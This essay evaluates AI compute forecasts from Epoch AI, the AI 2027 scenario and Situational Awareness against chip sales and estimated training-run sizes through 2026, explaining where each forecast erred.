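The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was expanding production of the H100. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026).

To compare this with the 2024 range, the growth in production has to be multiplied by the assumed improvement in chip speed:

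1.3 × 1.44 ≈ 1.9 and 2.0 × 1.44 ≈ 2.9

Epoch AI's assumptions thus implied that the computing power of each year's chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9. The factor so far has been 2.5, in the upper half of the range. The middle of the range, 2.3, is the same as the growth rate Epoch AI found for the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019.

Counting only chips would have led to a different conclusion. The table adds up Nvidia's and Google's sales for the first nine months of each year, using the January 2026 version of the data. It counts two logic dies in each Blackwell chip and one in every other chip.

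| Nvidia and Google, January–September | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4.2 million | 5.3 million | 1.3x |
| Logic dies | 4.2 million | 7.4 million | 1.8x |
| Computing power (H100e) | 2.5 million | 7.8 million | 3.1x |

Epoch AI projected the production of dies, and warned that the number of chips might grow more slowly if designers put several dies in one package. The number of dies grew by 76 percent, well inside Epoch AI's range, while the number of chips grew by 27 percent, just below the bottom of it. Computing power tripled, faster than the average since 2024, because both companies were switching to much faster chips. Google's TPU v6e, for example, is nearly five times as fast as the v5e it replaced.

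The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters while their combined computing power doubled. A forecaster who takes a growth rate for chip numbers from one source and one for computing power from another can easily count the improvement in chip speed twice, or leave it out.

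The measured growth rate also depends on the years included, as it does for training runs. The January version of the data showed quarterly sales growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that fit included the surge of 2023. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year yields four times as much computing power as growth of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may be only a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the sales figures.

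Even with a slowdown, the 2024 estimate of total supply looks low. The stock of chips sold tripled in 2025, to roughly 20 million H100e. If it only doubled each year after that, it would pass 100 million, the number the trend requires, in the spring of 2028. It would reach 320 million at the end of 2029 and 640 million at the end of 2030, while Epoch AI's median implies about 400 million.

The assumed 20 percent share of leading-edge wafers for AI chips may also prove too low. Epoch AI put the share at about 12 percent for 2025, and AI has since taken over much of TSMC's 3-nanometer production. Epoch AI also calculated in 2024 that in the extreme case where TSMC used all its 5-nanometer and newer lines for AI chips until 2030, the largest training run would be 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The shortage of 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 is a reason to expect slower growth for a year or two, but the stock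 of AI chips would still be larger than Epoch AI projected.

### Skilled labor as a limit

With enough money, chipmakers can add machines and buildings faster than they can train engineers. Epoch AI mentioned in 2024 that new packaging plants and wafer factories need specialized staff, but it did not model this. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt (2025) treated skilled labor as the main constraint in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a paper for an ICML workshop on technical AI governance. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034, though they considered a large expansion beyond current production plausible.

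Cumulative compute here is best read as all the operations that the world's AI chips could perform up to that year. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at 8-bit speed and 40 percent utilization. If this capacity grows 2.5 times a year until the end of 2034, the total over those nine years will be about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, which is 500 times less than the limit of 10³⁶. Capacity would have to grow more than fivefold every year to reach that limit.

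The labor limit therefore does not restrict current growth in chip production or the trend in training runs, which would reach about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2034 at fourfold annual growth. It matters for scenarios in which chip production speeds up enormously. Negele and colleagues write that their result makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate, their paper mainly rules out the most extreme possibilities for the 2030s.

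### Feasible runs and expected runs

A feasible run is one that a developer could carry out if it planned for it in time, while an expected run is one that a forecaster thinks will happen. The expected run is smaller because developers rarely put everything they could into one model.

Epoch AI calculated that a developer with a quarter of the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 could complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, but Grok 4, released in July 2025, took only a twelfth as much compute as Epoch AI had calculated. No developer is known to have used 500,000 of these chips for a single six-month run.

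The 80 percent share for training is the clearest example of a value that is feasible but a poor guide to what developers do. Epoch AI reasoned that a company could first use most of its chips for one training run and later use them to serve customers. It did not separately deduct compute for experiments, which use most of the research compute at the companies with published figures.

Developers must also be willing to pay. Epoch AI left open whether they would be, though it argued that investors might invest trillions of dollars in AI that could replace human labor, since wages worldwide come to about $60 trillion a year. Epoch AI's later *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but at investments of around $300 billion it may have to wait four to five years for a new chip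 factory. Companies then have to commit money long before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written for governments, distinguishes what chip production could allow from what will happen. It concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment is sustained, and adds that nobody knows whether it will be. It also says chip production could allow a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, or about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is twice Epoch AI's median estimate for chips and ten times its estimate for all four limits together, so a reader who took the figure as a forecast would expect far too large a run.

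Because of this distinction, the estimate should be scored against the number and speed of the chips produced, and by that measure it has done well so far. If the largest training run of 2030 turns out to be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, that would not show that Epoch AI was wrong about chips, since developers may have chosen to use less compute than they could have. An error ratio based on the size of the run would measure something Epoch AI did not predict.

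### How much a fifty-fold range can settle

The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips could be made by 2030 is fifty times the low end. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would take almost three years after 2030 to grow by the same factor.

The range can still rule out some trend lines. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, training compute would reach the bottom of the range after six years of growth at 3.7 times a year, and the top at 7.1 times a year. The rate of 9.5 that Epoch AI found for language models since 2017 would lead to almost 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, about six times the top of the range, so forecasters in 2024 had good reason not to extend that trend to 2030.

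The estimate's range is too wide to distinguish between fourfold and fivefold annual growth. After six years, those rates lead to training runs of 1.6 × 10²⁹ and 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which differ by a factor of almost four but are both within the range.

Most of the range in Epoch AI's estimate comes from uncertainty about the number and speed of the chips. World compute in 2030 varies by a factor of 20, the length of the training run by a factor of 4.5, and the fraction of compute available for one run by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying these gives a factor of 225, but the extremes are unlikely to occur together. If the three varied independently, the combined range would span a factor of about 30.

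Epoch AI's range is wider than that, probably because it assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and the length of training runs. The sign looks like a mistake, because Epoch AI's stated reason is that developers would train for longer if chips were scarce, which implies a negative correlation. By the same rough calculation, a correlation of −0.5 would narrow the range to about 16.

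The uncertainty about chip supply has shrunk further because fewer years are left to project. A forecaster at the end of 2026 can start from the chips sold by the end of 2025 and project only four years of growth, to the end of 2029. Even if growth could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.9 times a year, the high estimate of the computing power of the chips sold in 2029 would be five to six times the low one. Sales data can't narrow the other two inputs, which are how many of the chips one developer will put into a single run and how long the run will last.

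## The AI 2027 compute forecast of April 2025

The AI 2027 compute forecast is easier to test than Epoch AI's chip estimate for 2030, published eight months earlier, because it gives a figure for every year from 2025 to 2027. Romeo Dean wrote it to accompany *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story he co-wrote with four others. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI systems that automate its research and become superintelligent in 2027.

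Dean estimated how many chips the world would make, then how many of them the leading company would use, and then how much of that company's compute would go to training. He called the first two steps uncertain but informed, and the third a best guess.

### Faster chips and more of them

Dean measured production by the total area of AI silicon instead of the number of chips. World compute then grows with the computing power per unit of area and with the area produced:

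1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2 times a year

The AI 2027 compute forecast projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 per year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

The 1.35 figure is Epoch AI's historical trend for chip efficiency, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. At 16-bit precision, an H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a B200 performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵. He expected Rubin to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ three years after the H100's peak. Rubin would then be six times as fast as the H100 but contain 2.4 times as much silicon, so computing power per unit of area would rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year. Using the sixfold figure would have counted the extra silicon twice.

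The 1.65 comes from packaging and memory, which he expected to limit production through 2027. Output of both had grown about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. Dean thought both would beat the 1.6-fold annual growth that TSMC and SK Hynix expected, and double each year. He then made an allowance of 1.2 a year for harder manufacturing, since memory stacks were going from 8 layers to 12 and 16, and new kinds of packaging would lower yields and force TSMC to change its production lines:

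2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.65

The two adjustments nearly cancel, so the final rate is close to the suppliers' announced rate of 1.6. Dean did not calculate the allowance of 1.2 from anything, and the forecast is fairly sensitive to it. After three years, an allowance of 1.1 would give 1.65 times as much world compute as an allowance of 1.3.

The forecast treated wafer supply as a limit on chip production only from 2028. Dean estimated that TSMC had made 2.5 million wafers on its 5- and 3-nanometer lines in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized dies, and that AI chips had used only 3 percent of them. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of that capacity by 2027. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to slow the annual growth of chip production from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25.

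| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI silicon produced (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips produced (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at end of year (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is roughly the product of the first two. The stock includes about 2 million H100e from before 2023, and Dean assumed that chips stay usable for about four years. The last step in the second row is slightly larger than the trend because he expected companies to use AI to design specialized chips in 2027. The supply forecast for that year therefore depends a little on the AI 2027 scenario.

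### The leading company's share

Dean used OpenAI as his example of a leading company. From reports of its costs he estimated that it was renting about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5 percent of the world's stock. He expected the share to grow 1.5-fold a year and reach 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027:

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

The company's compute would grow about 40-fold over three years. Most of that comes from growth in the world's stock of compute, which increases almost twelvefold in the table, and the rest comes from the company's larger share of it.

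The larger share depends on what cloud companies build and for whom. Dean expected Microsoft's share of the world's AI chips to rise from 13 to 18 percent, mainly because of OpenAI, and Amazon's to grow to 18 percent, partly to serve Anthropic. The shares of smaller cloud companies and most other countries would shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic would own some data centers by 2027 but still rent most of their chips.

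### The training runs in the scenario

The last step turns the company's compute into models. Dean assumed that about 40 percent of it would go to training until 2027:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Part used for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
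| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

For Agent-1, the first three numbers multiply to about 650,000 H100e. At 16-bit speed and the 30 percent utilization that Dean used for the company's overall budget, seven months of training gives

650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 18.4 million seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The same calculation comes close to his figures for the other two models. In less than two years, OpenBrain goes from a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP to runs on the order of 10²⁸ FLOP. Training Agent-2 takes about a thousand times as much compute as training GPT-4 did. Two more models follow in 2027, each adding about 10²⁸ FLOP to the earlier training.

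Training compute grows 20-fold in the 22 months from Agent-0 to Agent-2, or about fivefold a year. The supply-chain model therefore implies almost the same growth in training compute as trend extrapolation. The company's own compute grows more slowly, and longer training runs make up much of the difference.

The calculation assigns all of the company's training compute to one model at a time, although Dean knew that OpenAI had not done this in 2024. He thought its largest run of pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) had used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100s for four months, and that much of the remaining training compute had gone to reinforcement learning.

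### How the supply forecast did in 2025

The forecast predicted a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted about 20 million sold by then, which gives an error ratio of 0.9. The ratio would be 1.1 to 1.5 if measured against the 12 to 16 million already in operation. Chips sold are the fairer comparison because Dean built his total from production and shipments, although he called it the compute "available". However, his calculation of training runs treats the whole stock as ready for use.

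Using an outcome from the wrong month would also change the forecast's score. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) described the first version of the sales data, released on January 8, 2026. The forecast would look about 20 percent too high against the total in that version, but the later count includes the roughly 4 million H100e that the industry sold in the last quarter of 2025.

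The forecast put chip production during 2025 at 11 million H100e. If the stock tripled to 20 million that year, sales were about 13 million, giving an error ratio of 0.8. Dean expected production to grow 2.2-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024.

The total came out well partly because two errors offset each other. Dean's stock at the end of 2024 was 8.5 million, but a tripling to 20 million implies that it was just under 7 million. He then had it grow 2.1-fold:

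(8.5 ÷ 6.7) × (2.1 ÷ 3.0) ≈ 0.9

The starting levels differ partly because he counted older chips that Epoch AI's sales record leaves out. The growth error matters more for 2026 and 2027.

Epoch AI's sales figures also suggest that Dean underestimated growth in chip efficiency more than growth in chip production. In the first nine months of 2025, Nvidia and Google sold 1.8 times as many logic dies as a year earlier, while Dean had forecast 1.6 times as much silicon. Computing power per die also rose about 1.8-fold, against his forecast of 1.35. The comparison is rough because dies vary in size and the figures cover only two companies. Still, his analysis of packaging and memory, which took the most work, seems to have held up better than the efficiency trend he borrowed. That trend describes a steady improvement, while the average chip sold improves in jumps, when factories switch from one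 generation to the next.

For the leading company, growth of 3.4 times from 460,000 H100e gives 1.56 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million, so the error ratio is again 0.9. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, such estimates could change by 10 to 25 percent depending only on how they count the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. The forecast's error is therefore within the uncertainty of the estimate.

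| End of 2025, or during the year | Forecast | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, chips sold | 18 million H100e | 20 million | 0.9 |
| World stock, chips installed | 18 million H100e | 12–16 million | 1.1–1.5 |
| Chips produced in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13 million | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.56 million H100e | 1.7 million | 0.9 |

### What the forecast implies for 2026

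Dean expected production of 25 million H100e in 2026 and a stock of 40 million at the end of the year. The industry had already sold 20 million by the start of 2026, so it would have to sell only 20 million more to reach that stock, about 1.5 times its 2025 sales.

Sales have been growing much faster than that. If the 2.5-fold annual growth that You measured lasted through December, the industry would sell about 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total sold to 53 million. The error ratios would be about 0.75 for both production and the stock of chips sold. Assuming a one-quarter delay, about 42 million H100e would be in operation, very close to the forecast. A slowdown late in the year would bring the count of chips sold closer to the forecast as well.

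The shortage of 3-nanometer wafers makes such a slowdown possible, and it came about two years before Dean expected wafers to matter. He mistakenly treated the 5- and 3-nanometer lines as one pool. His arithmetic was sound, since doubling each year from 3 percent in 2023 gives 12 percent in 2025, the same as Epoch AI's first estimate for that year. In July 2026, AI chips still brought in only about a third of TSMC's revenue, as Morgan reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (2026).

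### The authors' own grading

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It scored each quantitative prediction by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. A score of 1 means that progress was on pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the group estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

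The compute predictions did better. The group judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the scenario was published. That would mean the largest training run had hardly grown in a year. The group said its uncertainty was extremely wide because companies disclose so little about training compute.

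Compute accounts for 7 of the 15 graded predictions, so AI Futures Project averaged within categories first to keep compute from dominating the result. It reasoned that the main uncertainty about AI timelines is how capable a given amount of compute makes a model. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Averaging by category is fair for judging a scenario about AI capabilities, but it makes the 65 percent a poor summary of how the compute forecast performed.

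Epoch AI's figures support the group's favorable assessment of its own supply forecast, although a group may be generous when it grades its own predictions. A pace score and an error ratio can also give different impressions of the same forecast. The world's stock grew faster than forecast in 2025, so it counts as ahead of pace, even though the forecast total was only 10 percent below the number of chips sold.

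The group expected growth in training compute to slow in the coming years, and it took this into account when it revised its timeline. The scenario had placed the leap from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027, and the revision moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Why the training-run forecast was too high

The supply forecast was within about 20 percent for chips sold, but the forecasts of training runs were much further off. Agent-0 was supposed to be complete by May 2025 with 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, and Agent-1 by February 2026 with eight times as much compute as Grok 4. The error is smaller if a company secretly trained a larger model, but the authors did not believe that any had.

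If Dean had used the more accurate supply figure of 20 million H100e instead of 18 million, the forecast size of Agent-1 would have been 11 percent larger and the error would have grown.

The error came from the last step. During Agent-1's training period, all of the company's chips together could have performed

18 million × 0.09 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 18.4 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A run the size of Grok 4 takes less than 6 percent of that, but Dean assigned 40 percent to a single model. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 also suggests a small fraction. Dean's figure is far too high for one final training run, though it may be reasonable for all the training a company does.

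Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, according to AI Futures Project. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. A company facing such demand earns more in the short term by using new chips to serve customers than by reserving them for a larger model.

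Companies also found ways to improve models without a larger training run from scratch. Outsiders generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all came from further training of one base model, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. AI Futures Project found that releases had become more frequent and that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the scenario gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months. When competitors are this close, a company has less reason to spend seven to eleven months on one model, as OpenBrain does.

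The location of OpenAI's chips may also have limited the size of its training runs. Dean noted that OpenAI rented chips from at least three providers and seemed to have only one cluster of about 100,000 H100s. He doubted that its data centers were connected well enough for a larger run in 2024. A company's total number of chips can therefore grow faster than the number it can use together.

His model partly accounts for this. Pre-training falls from 60 percent of training compute in 2024 to 40 percent in 2026 and 10 percent or less in 2027, with the rest going to further training of existing models. But the table of runs still counts all training compute under one model's name, so its figures are better read as an upper limit on the compute a company could put into a model and its successive updates.

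### The expected slowdown from lithography

More recent forecasts show world compute growing more slowly toward 2030 because they account for the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which Dean's model for 2025 to 2027 does not include. Chipmakers buy these machines from the Dutch company ASML and use them to print the finest patterns on wafers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that a shortage of the machines will slow growth in the world's AI compute from about 2.2 times a year in 2026 to 1.25 times by 2031, compared with a historical rate of 3.4 times.

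These figures measure compute in gigawatts of data-center power. According to the Epoch AI trend that Dean used, the calculations new chips do per watt increase by a factor of about 1.26 a year, so growth of 1.25 times in power would mean growth of about 1.6 times in H100e. Dean's figure of 1.25 for the years after 2027 matches Europe 2031's number but refers to a different quantity, the output of chips before any gain in efficiency.

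Europe 2031 cites unpublished work by the AI Futures Project as a source for the slowdown. The project's 2025 spreadsheet forecast 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 forecast gives the project's updated figure as 300 gigawatts, almost a third lower. Europe 2031 fitted an S-shaped curve to the updated forecast and extended it by a year, to 373 gigawatts in 2031. The much slower growth in 2031, 24%, is partly a result of using that curve, since any S-shaped curve levels off.

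The old figure of 435 was also hard to reconcile with Dean's text. In his table, new chips add 33 gigawatts in 2027 and bring the total to 62. If chip output then grew by a factor of only 1.25 a year, as he expected, and efficiency stayed on trend, the total would be about 245 gigawatts in 2030, without subtracting any retired chips. So the updated figure may bring the spreadsheet closer to the slowdown he had already described.

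Europe 2031 checked its total of 373 gigawatts against the expected number of EUV lithography machines. Building on an estimate by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, it assumed that factories would have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could make enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts. Reaching the forecast total would take about 39 to 44 percent of that output, because it requires adding about 343 gigawatts to the roughly 30 that existed at the start of 2026. Half of the output would supply 390 to 430 gigawatts, so lithography would allow somewhat faster growth than the forecast. Europe 2031 points to memory and packaging as further limits.

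Some evidence suggests a long shortage. In October 2026 ASML expected supply to fall short through 2028, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says AI Chip Demand Is Stretching Into 2030* (2026). But growth could also slow for other reasons. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower growth in AI companies' revenue, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers. If those problems persist, they may limit growth more than the supply of lithography machines does.

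The draft said the AI Futures Project would publish its update with a scenario called AI 2030, but no scenario of that name has appeared. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), came out on July 9, 2026, and describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Dean is again a co-author, and the supplements listed by AI Futures Project include one called *Compute in Plan A*. The scenario is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say it is not a prediction, so its compute figures should not be scored like those of 2025 unless they describe what would happen without the plan. The 300-gigawatt figure therefore rests on Europe 2031's account of the project's work.

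If the slowdown arrives, it will affect training runs even at a company whose share of world compute keeps growing. If world compute grows 1.6 times a year in H100e and the leading company's share still grows 1.5 times, the company's compute would grow 2.4 times a year, about half the rate at which frontier training runs have grown.

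## The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 against the trend

AI 2027 forecast larger training runs than any developer is known to have completed. A trend line makes similar demands. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from that point implies these sizes for the largest run:

| Date | At 4x a year (FLOP) | At 5x a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
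| July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| September 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| December 2026 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ |

Grok 4's training run used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend's projection for July 2025 is about equal to that estimate at the lower growth rate and about 1.7 times as large at the higher one, so the trend held up well for more than two years after GPT-4.

There is much less evidence after that. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and there seem to be no comparable estimates for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or later Grok models. If Grok 4 were still the largest run in December 2026, the trend's prediction for that date would be 7 to 16 times too high. More likely, some developers have trained larger models without publishing the figures. Epoch AI still reports a fivefold growth rate, but this is weak evidence that the trend has continued,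 because the rate is fitted to known runs and the largest recent ones may be missing.

### "Situational Awareness" after one year

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very fast AI progress. He expected training compute to multiply by about 3.2 each year (half an order of magnitude), starting from GPT-4. An audit in June 2025 compared his figures with public data and concluded that most of them were roughly on track.

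The table applies his rate and the two faster ones to four large models from 2025. Grok 4 came out after the audit. The estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Estimate (FLOP) | Error ratio at 3.2x | At 4x | At 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
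| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Aschenbrenner's rate was too low for xAI's models and too high for the others. The audit treated this as rough support for his forecast, which is fair if the forecast describes a typical leading model. If it describes the largest run, only xAI's models are relevant, and the faster rates fit better. The estimates for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 are much less certain than the one for Grok 3.

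Grok 3 was on the fivefold growth trend in February 2025. Grok 4 came out five months later and used only about 9 percent more compute, while the trend implied 70 to 90 percent more. At Grok 4's launch, xAI said it had pre-trained both models with the same amount of compute.

The audit also covered Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Multiplying six by its 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of what Aschenbrenner's rate implied for that month. The audit suggested that overheads such as communication between chips could raise the total two- to sixfold. This is hard to accept because communication takes time but very little arithmetic, and for Llama 3.1 405B the same rule came within about 5 percent of the hardware estimate.

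Aschenbrenner's forecast of cluster size did worse at first. He expected the largest training cluster to have about 100,000 H100e in 2024 and a million in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in mid-2025. The audit found no single training run on more than 100,000 to 150,000 chips. Total chip production was keeping up with his forecast, so the audit attributed the shortfall to the difficulty of connecting, cooling and powering so many chips in one place.

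By November 2026 the largest data center had passed his figure. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, which xAI's successor SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, has a capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. But a developer may not use a whole cluster to train one model. The largest 2026 run with a disclosed chip count used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s.

Data center capacity had for some time been growing faster than the compute used in known training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured the largest site of December 2025 by how many times it could train GPT-4 in a month. Twenty such runs take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that site could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks.

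### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 gives almost the same figure for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out only six months earlier.

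A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been difficult for OpenAI at the time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for the run. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, 200,000 H100s take almost five months to perform 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments, and Josh You thought it would have been irresponsible to commit around half of them to one run for three months.

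People who expected a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 also expected it too soon. Training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about three years, and a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute was not due until the first half of 2026. This timing explains why GPT-5 did not reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but it does not explain why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason step by step, which made additional post-training very productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million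 of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs at least as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training without them. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test used to measure performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but post-training a larger model takes more time and compute, because the model has to work through many practice tasks and each new recipe needs many experiments. Suitable tasks also take time to design. OpenAI was in a hurry, and Anthropic's models were better at coding. Josh You believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

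This account is an inference, since OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. It fits the known facts better than the idea that OpenAI had run out of chips, because Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller.

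### The prediction for GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because post-training could not remain a small share of the total. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, and any further increase would require a larger total compute budget. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that its prediction could be wrong if good training data or practice tasks ran short.

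OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model was built on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. GPT-4.5 was also an OpenAI model, so if "largest" refers to compute, GPT-6 Astra used more than GPT-4.5 and the prediction was correct.

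The company might have meant the number of chips. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. But the chips were Nvidia Blackwells, and 100,000 of them running at 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization would match even Grok 4's compute in about two months. GPT-4.5 probably used less compute than Grok 4, so Epoch AI was very likely right.

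The prediction was modest, however. If the trend had held, the largest training run would have grown 8- to 12-fold in the 18 months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and Astra. Whether training compute has returned to the trend depends on the size of Astra's training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

A rough estimate is possible. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, OpenAI's vice president for research, Aidan Clark, said that the company used the 100,000-plus GPUs for pre-training. If each performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as a B200 does at 16-bit precision, three months of training gives

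100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Six months of training in 8-bit arithmetic would give four times as much, about 3 × 10²⁷. Post-training would add to either figure, and "more than 100,000" could mean considerably more.

On these assumptions, the largest known training run grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.3 a year between GPT-4 and Astra. The fourfold trend line is near the top of that range. To reach the fivefold line, 100,000 chips would have needed to train in 8-bit arithmetic for about ten months. Aschenbrenner's slower rate was too low for Grok 3, but it gives 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026, well inside the range.

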